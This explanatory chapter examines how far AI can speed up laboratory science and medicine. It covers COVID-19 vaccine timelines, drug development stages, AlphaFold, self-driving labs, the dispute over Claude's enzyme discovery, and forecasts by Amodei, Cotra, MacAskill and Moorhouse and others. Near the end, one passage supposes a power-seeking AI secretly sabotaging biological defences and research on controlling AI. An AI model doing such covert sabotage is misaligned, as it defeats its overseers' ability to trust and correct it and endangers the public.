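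## Measured speedups in laboratory science and medicine

Mathematicians can start checking a proof as soon as an AI has written it, but biologists usually have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond. Faster thinking doesn't shorten that wait, but money and organisation can, and the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 give an idea of how much.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna, a US company, and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

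| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making a first batch and preparing the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety, dose and immune response | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the main result | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |
| **Total** | | **342** |

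Design took less than 1 percent of the time, so designers who thought ten times faster would have saved less than two days.

Moderna's vaccine took so little time to design because researchers had done most of the work years earlier. The vaccine gives cells the instructions for making the virus's spike protein, which changes shape when the virus infects a cell. Antibodies work best against the earlier shape. By 2017, researchers working on MERS, a related virus, had found that replacing two amino acids holds the spike in that shape, and Moderna's vaccine uses the same method. Moderna had already fixed its design when the new virus's own spike structure was published in February, although Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, credit the rapid determination of that structure with enabling such designs.

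Most of the other time savings came from money and parallel work. A company normally finishes one trial, studies the results and finds funding before it prepares the next. In 2020 Moderna began its large trial before the second of its early trials had finished, and the US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The pandemic also helped, because a vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants fall ill, and the virus was spreading fast. By 30 November, 196 of the roughly 30,000 participants had developed COVID-19, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group.

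About three of the large trial's four months were unavoidable under its design and the FDA's rules. Participants received their two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second dose.

This was roughly a tenfold speedup over the ten years or so that a new vaccine usually takes, but only about fourfold over the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which had held the record at about four years. Neither comparison is controlled, and both leave out the earlier research on MERS.

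The same approach would not work for every disease. Researchers identified HIV in the 1980s, and governments have paid for several large vaccine trials, but nobody has yet found a design that works. Better ideas would probably help more here than faster trials.

### Where the years go in drug development

Most drugs are developed without a crash programme. In the table below, the durations of the first four stages come from *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The other durations are averages for 2011 to 2020 from a report by BIO, the US biotechnology industry's trade association.

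| Stage | Years | Has AI shortened it? | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on a chosen protein | 1.0 | Yes, in some projects | Making and testing molecules |
| Turning them into promising compounds | 1.5 | Yes, in some projects | Making and testing molecules |
| Refining the best ones | 2.0 | Yes, in some projects | Making and testing molecules |
| Safety tests in animals | 1.0 | It might, by predicting harmful effects | Biology and rules |
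| Phase 1 trials, mainly of safety | 2.3 | It might, through faster planning | Biology and rules |
| Phase 2 trials, the first real test of whether the drug works | 3.6 | It might, through better choice of patients | Recruitment and the pace of the disease |
| Phase 3 trials, which confirm the effect in many patients | 3.3 | It might, through faster recruitment | Recruitment and the pace of the disease |
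| Regulatory review | 1.3 | It might, by preparing and checking documents | Rules |
| **Total** | **16.0** | | |

The first three stages of drug development take 4.5 of the 16 years. If AI made them ten times faster and changed nothing else, a drug would still take about 12 years, a speedup of only 1.3 times. Even if they took no time, the speedup would be 1.4 times.

The trials could be shorter. A phase 2 trial may treat each patient for only 12 weeks, and much of the remaining time goes into planning, finding patients and deciding what to do next. If the trials and the review took half as long, and AI also made the first three stages ten times faster, the total would fall to about 6.7 years. AI could do some of the planning, but hospitals and regulators would also have to change how they work.

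Successful drugs now take 10.5 years on average to go from the start of phase 1 trials to approval. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to help cure most diseases in five to ten years, which is less than that average.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to choose drug targets and design molecules, reported in 2025 that its projects had taken 13 months on average to produce a candidate ready for safety tests. This is about four times as fast as the 4.5 years in the table. But the figure comes from the company, and nobody ran the same projects without AI. Projects that start from a well-understood protein also go faster, with or without AI.

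Reaching trials sooner doesn't help if the drug then fails. Exscientia, another AI company, and its Japanese partner took about a year to find DSP-1181, which entered phase 1 in January 2020. They dropped it after that trial.

*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues, counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 (88 percent) had succeeded, compared with BIO's average of 52 percent for all drugs. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 (40 percent) had succeeded, compared with an average of 29 percent.

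The phase 1 result is encouraging because it suggests that AI helps chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or that the body handles badly. But it may also partly reflect the strong reason a small company with only one or two drugs has to move on to phase 2. The phase 2 result matters more, but it covers only ten drugs, and four successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

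The results published in 2025 were mixed. Insilico tested rentosertib, its drug for a disease that scars the lungs, in a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the drug needs a larger trial. In May, Recursion dropped its drug for a blood-vessel disorder of the brain because longer treatment did not confirm the early signs of benefit. In December, Takeda announced that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials. The chemists who designed it relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so not everyone would call it an AI-designed drug. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved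 a drug designed mainly by AI.

AI could contribute more by reducing failures than by saving time in the laboratory. At BIO's success rates, about 7.9 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved. If 88 percent passed phase 1 and the other rates stayed the same, the share would rise to 13 percent, and the same number of drugs entering phase 1 would lead to 1.7 times as many approvals. Companies would also have to run about 1.7 times as many phase 2 and phase 3 trials, though, so they would get only about 1.3 times as many approvals per trial. Each drug would still take as long as before. (The extra phase 1 successes could also simply fail later, in which case the gain would be smaller.)

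Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that a modest improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts the effect in patients can be worth as much as testing ten times as many molecules. An AI that generates candidates ten times faster may therefore achieve less than one that predicts slightly better which candidates will work in people.

### What happened after AlphaFold

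AlphaFold 2 is a much better test of how a sudden speedup in one step affects the rest of science. Solving a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein. In July 2021, researchers got free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

| Outcome | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures, whole field | Almost none | The years before AlphaFold |
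| Experimental structures submitted by AlphaFold users | 45 to 49% more | Other structural biology research |
| Papers per researcher using AlphaFold | 2.5% more | Other structural biology research |
| Papers per laboratory using AlphaFold | 5.1% more | Other structural biology research |
| Basic research on proteins with no earlier structure | 15 to 40% more | Proteins whose structure was already known |
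| Early drug research on those proteins | No clear change | Proteins whose structure was already known |

The figures for AlphaFold users come from *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2*, an analysis of five million papers, patents and protein structures by David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson (2025). The other figures come from a paper by Hill and Stein that had not been peer reviewed.

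The first two rows seem to conflict, because the total should rise if AlphaFold users submit almost 50 percent more structures. One possible explanation is that few structures came from users at first. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) found that about 850 entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, were linked to papers using AlphaFold by January 2023. The archive was growing by roughly 14,000 entries a year, so AlphaFold-linked entries made up about 4 percent of new entries. Even if AlphaFold had raised its users' output by 45 percent, the total would have been only about 1 percent higher.

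Another reason is that more productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu that found this among structural biologists. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce the problem, but they can't rule out that the users would have outperformed the others anyway. Google DeepMind (2025), which developed AlphaFold, quotes an increase of over 40 percent from their analysis. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the analysis, acknowledges Google DeepMind's support.

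Scientists kept doing slow experiments even when they could look up a prediction, partly because the predictions made the experiments easier. An X-ray experiment on a protein crystal produces a pattern of spots, and scientists usually turn that pattern into a structure by starting from a similar structure that is already known. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of Hill and Stein's paper, reports that for proteins with no relative whose structure had been solved, more than half of new structures were eventually being worked out from an AlphaFold prediction. Hill and Stein also suggest that specialists may prefer to continue the work they were trained for.

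A new tool can also take time to learn. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates how much AlphaFold led structural biologists to work with computer scientists, and finds that the effect weakened between 2022 and 2024. The paper attributes this to simpler tools and better tutorials, which allowed biologists to manage without help.

The best comparison is between proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold and proteins that did not. Hill and Stein used a database of about 570,000 well-studied proteins, of which only 8 percent had one. Biologists learned much more from AlphaFold's predictions about the other 92 percent, so research on those proteins should have grown if a lack of structures had been holding it back. It grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on the proteins that already had structures. This does not necessarily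 mean that biologists did 15 to 40 percent more research overall, because some may have moved from one group of proteins to the other.

So far, drug researchers have not turned to the proteins whose structures AlphaFold newly predicted. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether potential drugs bind to each protein, and found no shift towards these proteins in three years. The data are noisy and leave out tests that companies keep secret. Still, the finding is plausible. AlphaFold cut the time needed to get a protein's structure from months to minutes, but biologists usually have to learn what the protein does before anyone has a reason to aim a drug at it.

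### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. In 2020 a group at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days to find better catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. It found a mixture about six times as active as the ones it started with. No human team ran the same search for comparison.

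High throughput is of little use if the results are wrong. The A-Lab at Berkeley reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and others re-examined the data and argued that the lab had made no new materials. In their view, its software had misread many of the measurements, and many of the products were probably known compounds.

In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a flowing liquid. Earlier versions set the conditions, waited for the reaction to settle and measured the result once. The new one keeps changing the conditions and measures continuously, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same time. The laboratory may not find useful materials ten times faster, because many of those measurements are of similar mixtures.

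Software can also save time by choosing better experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), by Adesiji and colleagues, surveyed published comparisons and found that self-driving laboratories typically needed about a sixth as many experiments as a reference method to reach the same result. The reference method was often random choice, though, and the savings would be smaller against experiments chosen by a good chemist.

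A higher success rate in protein design saves months only if the laboratory would otherwise have needed another round of tests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that when Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets, over 20 percent of the designs worked, ranging from none to 90 percent depending on the target. If a laboratory tested 96 designs at once, it would expect about two to work at a 2 percent success rate and about 19 at 20 percent, but the test would take equally long.

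Most laboratory work is also less repetitive than this. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, thinks robots are not close to managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a new enzyme system found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme from a family known for copying RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our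 scientists".

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes how Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and ended with 19 reports for people to review (Constantin 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If that means three weeks to three months, Claude was between 23 and 100 times faster in calendar time. But the weeks-to-months figure is the company's own estimate, and nobody measured how long a person would take.

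Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent PhD graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same system. He had worked on it for four years and shared drafts and analyses with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own* (2026). Dividing four years by 21.5 hours gives a speedup of about 1,600, but that number is meaningless because his four years covered much more than one database search.

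Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, but he told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that information about it might have reached the model through training. Anthropic denies having trained on users' transcripts. Mestre thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In either case, people would have done part of the work before the 21.5 hours began, and the true speedup would be smaller.

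Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that Claude seems to have spotted the pattern during the search. Records of the session show an agent noticing the repeats while reading the raw DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The records don't show how much the people who wrote the instructions already knew about where to look. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still considers it a real change that Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting.

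A fair test would give the same database and instructions to human specialists and to a model trained before Mestre shared anything, but it would measure only the search. Anthropic's scientists have since shown that the repeats are copied into separate short RNAs, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active and don't know what the system does. It took 25 years to get from the first sighting of CRISPR repeats in 1987 to the 2012 demonstration that they could be the basis of a gene-editing tool. Few people were working on CRISPR for most of that time, so the next such system could take far less. But even if it took only five years, finding the repeats three months sooner would shorten that time by about 5 percent.

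## Forecasts of compressed progress and the case against them

AlphaFold 2 and the first AI-designed drugs sped up particular steps of biological research but not the rest. The boldest forecasts concern AI that would do everything a researcher does except the manual work.

### Amodei's century of biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted in October 2024 that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can direct laboratory robots. Its owner could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

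Amodei starts by asking how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In research, the scarce things include data and experiments that take a fixed time. Some systems are also too chaotic to predict, and laws, habits and physics rule out some shortcuts. He expects these limits to restrict progress heavily at first and less over time, for example as AI develops cell tests that replace slower animal tests.

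He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR gene editing. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made years earlier, and most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

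Amodei is very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others, and a sequence that takes five years can't finish in one. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because any number of these sequences can run at the same time.

CRISPR, his main example of a late discovery, only partly supports his argument. Biologists didn't notice until 2005 that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Some of that delay came from missing data, because they needed databases with enough viral genomes to compare. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, 11 years after the 2012 gene-editing demonstration. Ten times as many discoveries would do little for patients within a decade if each one still took that long to become a treatment.

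Amodei replies that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. His reasoning is statistically sound, since a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. He thinks a drug that works very well could get through trials in about a year. This is less plausible for diseases that progress slowly, and he admits that scientists could double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it.

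His forecast for cancer goes somewhat beyond the trend he cites. Death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year, which would add up to an 87 percent fall over a century. He thinks a fall of 95 percent or more is possible, and even 95 percent would take almost 150 years at that rate.

*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects human failings, institutions and laws to slow progress more than he does. Nobody has measured how much these would hold back an AI of this kind.

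### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They base this on the growth of AI research effort. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a model of a given ability needs about a tenth as much computing power as it did the year before. Together these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, or by 2,400 percent. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, so AI effort is growing about 600 times faster.

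This gap hardly matters while AI contributes little to research. It starts to matter when AI systems can collectively do as much as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is fairly likely within a decade or two. In their conservative scenario, AI effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take only a 600-fold rise in total research effort. (With λ = 1 and β = 3, the earlier growth model gives about 380-fold for a steady rise.)

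All of this surplus is thinking, though. The forecast allows for slow experiments and scarce equipment by assuming that AI effort has to grow ten times as much as it would otherwise have to. That allowance may be far too small, because if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, even an unlimited amount of it may only double research effort. The forecast therefore depends less on how fast AI grows than on whether AI can find ways around experiments.

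MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think it can. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people or robots to run more of the rest. These are good reasons to expect a higher ceiling than today's methods allow, but they don't show that it is high enough.

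They also argue that slow fields needn't hold back the average. If half of technology advanced 20 times faster and the other half at its old pace, the average would be 10.5 times faster. That would count as a century in a decade, but if medicine were in the slow half, patients would see only ten years of progress. The argument also works only for fields that don't depend on each other, and many products draw on several fields, as when a new aircraft needs tested materials as well as better software.

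### Ten thousand years by 2050

Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at METR, gave a much larger figure on an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast released in February 2026. She sees a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers. She called this 10,000 years of progress, compared with the 25 that most people expect.

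Progress was very slow for most of those 10,000 years, so fitting it all into the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would take much less than a 400-fold speedup over today's pace. Cotra suggests that the economy grew by perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC, compared with about 2 percent now in the most advanced economies. An economy growing at 0.1 percent a year becomes about 22,000 times larger in 10,000 years, while one growing at 2 percent takes about 500 years to grow that much. To do it in 24 years, an economy would have to grow by about 52 percent a year.

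| Forecast | Progress | Calendar time | Average pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | 5 to 20 times |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 100 years of technology | Less than 10 years after AI matches human research effort | More than 10 times |
| Cotra | 10,000 years of economic and technological change | By 2050 | About 20 times |

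Cotra's forecast requires AI to automate physical production as well as thinking. She expects that in the early 2030s, AI will beat the best human experts at all computer-based work. One to a few years later, she thinks, it could control enough robots to run the chip factories, repair the machines and gather the raw materials. AI could then build more AI without waiting for human workers.

She points to history for support. In the distant past, more people had more ideas, which improved farming and allowed still more people to live, so growth sped up over thousands of years. Machines that can build more machines could restart that process. Sceptics point to the past 150 years, when growth in the leading economies stayed near 2 percent even as electricity, television and computers arrived.

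A more immediate question is whether there will be enough robots. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. Her opponent, Timothy, thinks AI might learn the necessary skills within ten years and still have too few robot bodies to use them. Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, which would take ten years to reach ten million a year if it doubled annually. Factory output might therefore limit what even very capable software could do.

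### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55 percent over ten years. He took AI to be capable of about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. He expected companies to find it profitable for 23 percent of that work within ten years, with cost savings of about 15 percent. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.7 percent, which he lowered to 0.55 percent because some of the remaining tasks are harder for AI to learn.

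Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on studies of early AI tools that helped people write documents and answer customers. If companies instead used AI for the whole 20 percent and halved the cost, his formula would still give only 10 percent over the decade. The formula measures the savings from doing existing work more cheaply. It leaves out new discoveries because Acemoglu thought large changes to science were unlikely within ten years. His number is therefore not evidence against Amodei's forecast.

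### More papers and less understanding

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) go further in *Could AI slow science?* and argue that AI could slow scientific progress. The numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially for decades, but by several measures breakthroughs have not kept pace. Universities and funders reward scientists for publishing a lot, and AI makes publishing easier but does not make breakthroughs more likely.

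AI can also spread errors. In a review of research that used machine learning, Kapoor and Narayanan found more than 600 papers affected by mistakes. A typical mistake is to test a model on its training data, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Even a model that predicts well can delay understanding. Astronomers once predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles around the Earth. A computer that helped them add circles would have improved their predictions and given them less reason to try putting the Sun at the centre.

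The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites two newer studies that support part of this argument. Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI research covered a slightly narrower range of topics. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that scientists who adopted language models wrote 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. In those papers, complex writing had become a sign of weaker work, although the adopters also cited a wider range of earlier research. The higher output may be because productive scientists adopt AI sooner, and neither study measures scientific progress directly.

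When researchers publish more papers, science can progress faster even if the average paper contributes less. If the number of papers doubled and the number of important ones rose by 10 percent, science would still gain, provided that people could find the important ones. AI would slow science only if errors and weak papers wasted more time than AI saved. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a plausible way for this to happen, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

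AlphaFold shows how forecasts that count researcher time can mislead. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for it, called it the equivalent of "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", according to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. The figure makes sense if each of 200 million structures would have taken a student five years. But biology didn't advance by anything like a billion years, because few of those structures were worth five years of anyone's time. Blekhman compares such claims to the productivity paradox, in which companies bought computers for years before productivity statistics showed much gain.

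### Do the objections apply only to weaker AI?

Forecasters can reply that the sceptics are describing AI that helps with parts of a scientist's job, while the forecasts are about AI that can do nearly all of it. Acemoglu's data, for example, come from chatbots that couldn't be trusted to run a research project. But forecasters could use the same reply to excuse any failed forecast, by saying that the AI wasn't powerful enough yet.

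The AI systems of late 2026 have some of the mathematical abilities that Amodei described, as OpenAI's October results showed. If Acemoglu's forecast of no large change within ten years included mathematics, it was wrong. But these systems haven't shown that they can run a biology programme from the first idea to a working treatment. The period covered by Amodei's forecast has therefore probably not begun, and slow progress in medicine so far doesn't refute it.

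Kapoor and Narayanan's concern has held up better than Acemoglu's as AI has improved, because specialists took a long time to understand some of the October proofs. Unless models also get better at explaining their results, more capable ones can widen the gap between what science produces and what scientists understand.

### Expert surveys

The research group AI Impacts received survey responses from 352 AI researchers in 2016 and 738 in 2022. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how likely it was that technological progress would then become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. In both surveys, the median answer was a 20 percent chance within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty. Most of the researchers invited didn't reply, and experts in machine learning aren't necessarily experts on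 economic growth or clinical trials.

It is too early to check those answers, but some others from 2016 can be checked. The median respondent expected AI to be able to both choose and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals by about 2059. AI models were proving theorems of that standard by 2026, although people still chose most of the problems. The survey's forecast for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker was around 2022, but no robot could do that by then. Two examples prove little, but researchers' forecasts may generally be too cautious for intellectual work such as mathematics and too optimistic for anything that needs physical work.

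A newer panel called LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts detailed questions to one or two hundred AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when they expect AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, well after the early 2030s, when Cotra expects even more capable AI. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These forecasts are only about when such AI will arrive and don't cover how fast science would advance afterwards.

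Answers also depend on what people take the question to mean. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where seven or eight of the ten speakers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked about this, some said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) more or less existed already.

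### New weapons and slow institutions

A tenfold speedup would bring new weapons sooner, along with cures and cheap energy. People who study catastrophic risk worry that governments would not keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In their timeline, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

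If everything sped up equally, people would have as much time relative to events as before, so the danger comes from the parts that stay slow. For a person, a tenfold speedup in technology would be like being awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day while the world carried on as usual.

Many institutions also have fixed timetables. The FDA must give 15 days' notice of an advisory committee meeting, and the meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does today, the 15-day notice period would span five months' worth of progress at today's pace. Treaties take far longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. With a tenfold speedup, technology would have made 230 years' worth of progress in that time.

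MacAskill and Moorhouse are particularly concerned about engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, and a robot-run industry that could build far more nuclear weapons than exist today. Even defensive technology can be dangerous, because a country that could reliably shoot down missiles might attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival that expected this might attack first. AI-controlled armies could also let a small group seize power without needing the loyalty of soldiers.

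Amodei himself says that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the level of AI that makes him worry for civilisation is the same level he expects to transform medicine.

### Can defences speed up too?

The main reply is that people can use the same AI for protection, just as police used cars to catch bank robbers who fled in them. Cotra wants companies and governments to redirect much of their AI from improving AI to defence once AI research starts to become automated. The AI could find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, detect new diseases early and speed up the production of protective equipment. It might also help rival governments find agreements that both would accept.

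This reply is strongest for software, where a company can copy a repair to millions of machines in a day. Even there, people can slow the work down. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview discovered vulnerabilities faster than anyone could fix them. Defence against disease involves more physical work, and trials took up most of the development time for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Cotra suggests stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, because AI may help least with tasks that take a long time to carry out.

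Her plan also needs some luck with timing. She says AI must go through a period of perhaps six months to a year when it is already very useful for defence but not yet uncontrollable. The plan fails if AI becomes excellent at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else. It also fails if the AI has its own goals and secretly does bad work, since a power-seeking system would have reason to sabotage both biological defences and research on controlling AI.

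A slower pace would give institutions more time to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest international agreements and safety tests before release. Cotra would like a pause just before AI starts to do AI research on its own, because she doesn't think 12 months would be enough to prepare. She has noticed that people on opposite sides of this debate often want similar speeds. Those who want to accelerate AI tend to expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35, while those who want to slow it down fear a transformation within a year or so and would like it to take ten.
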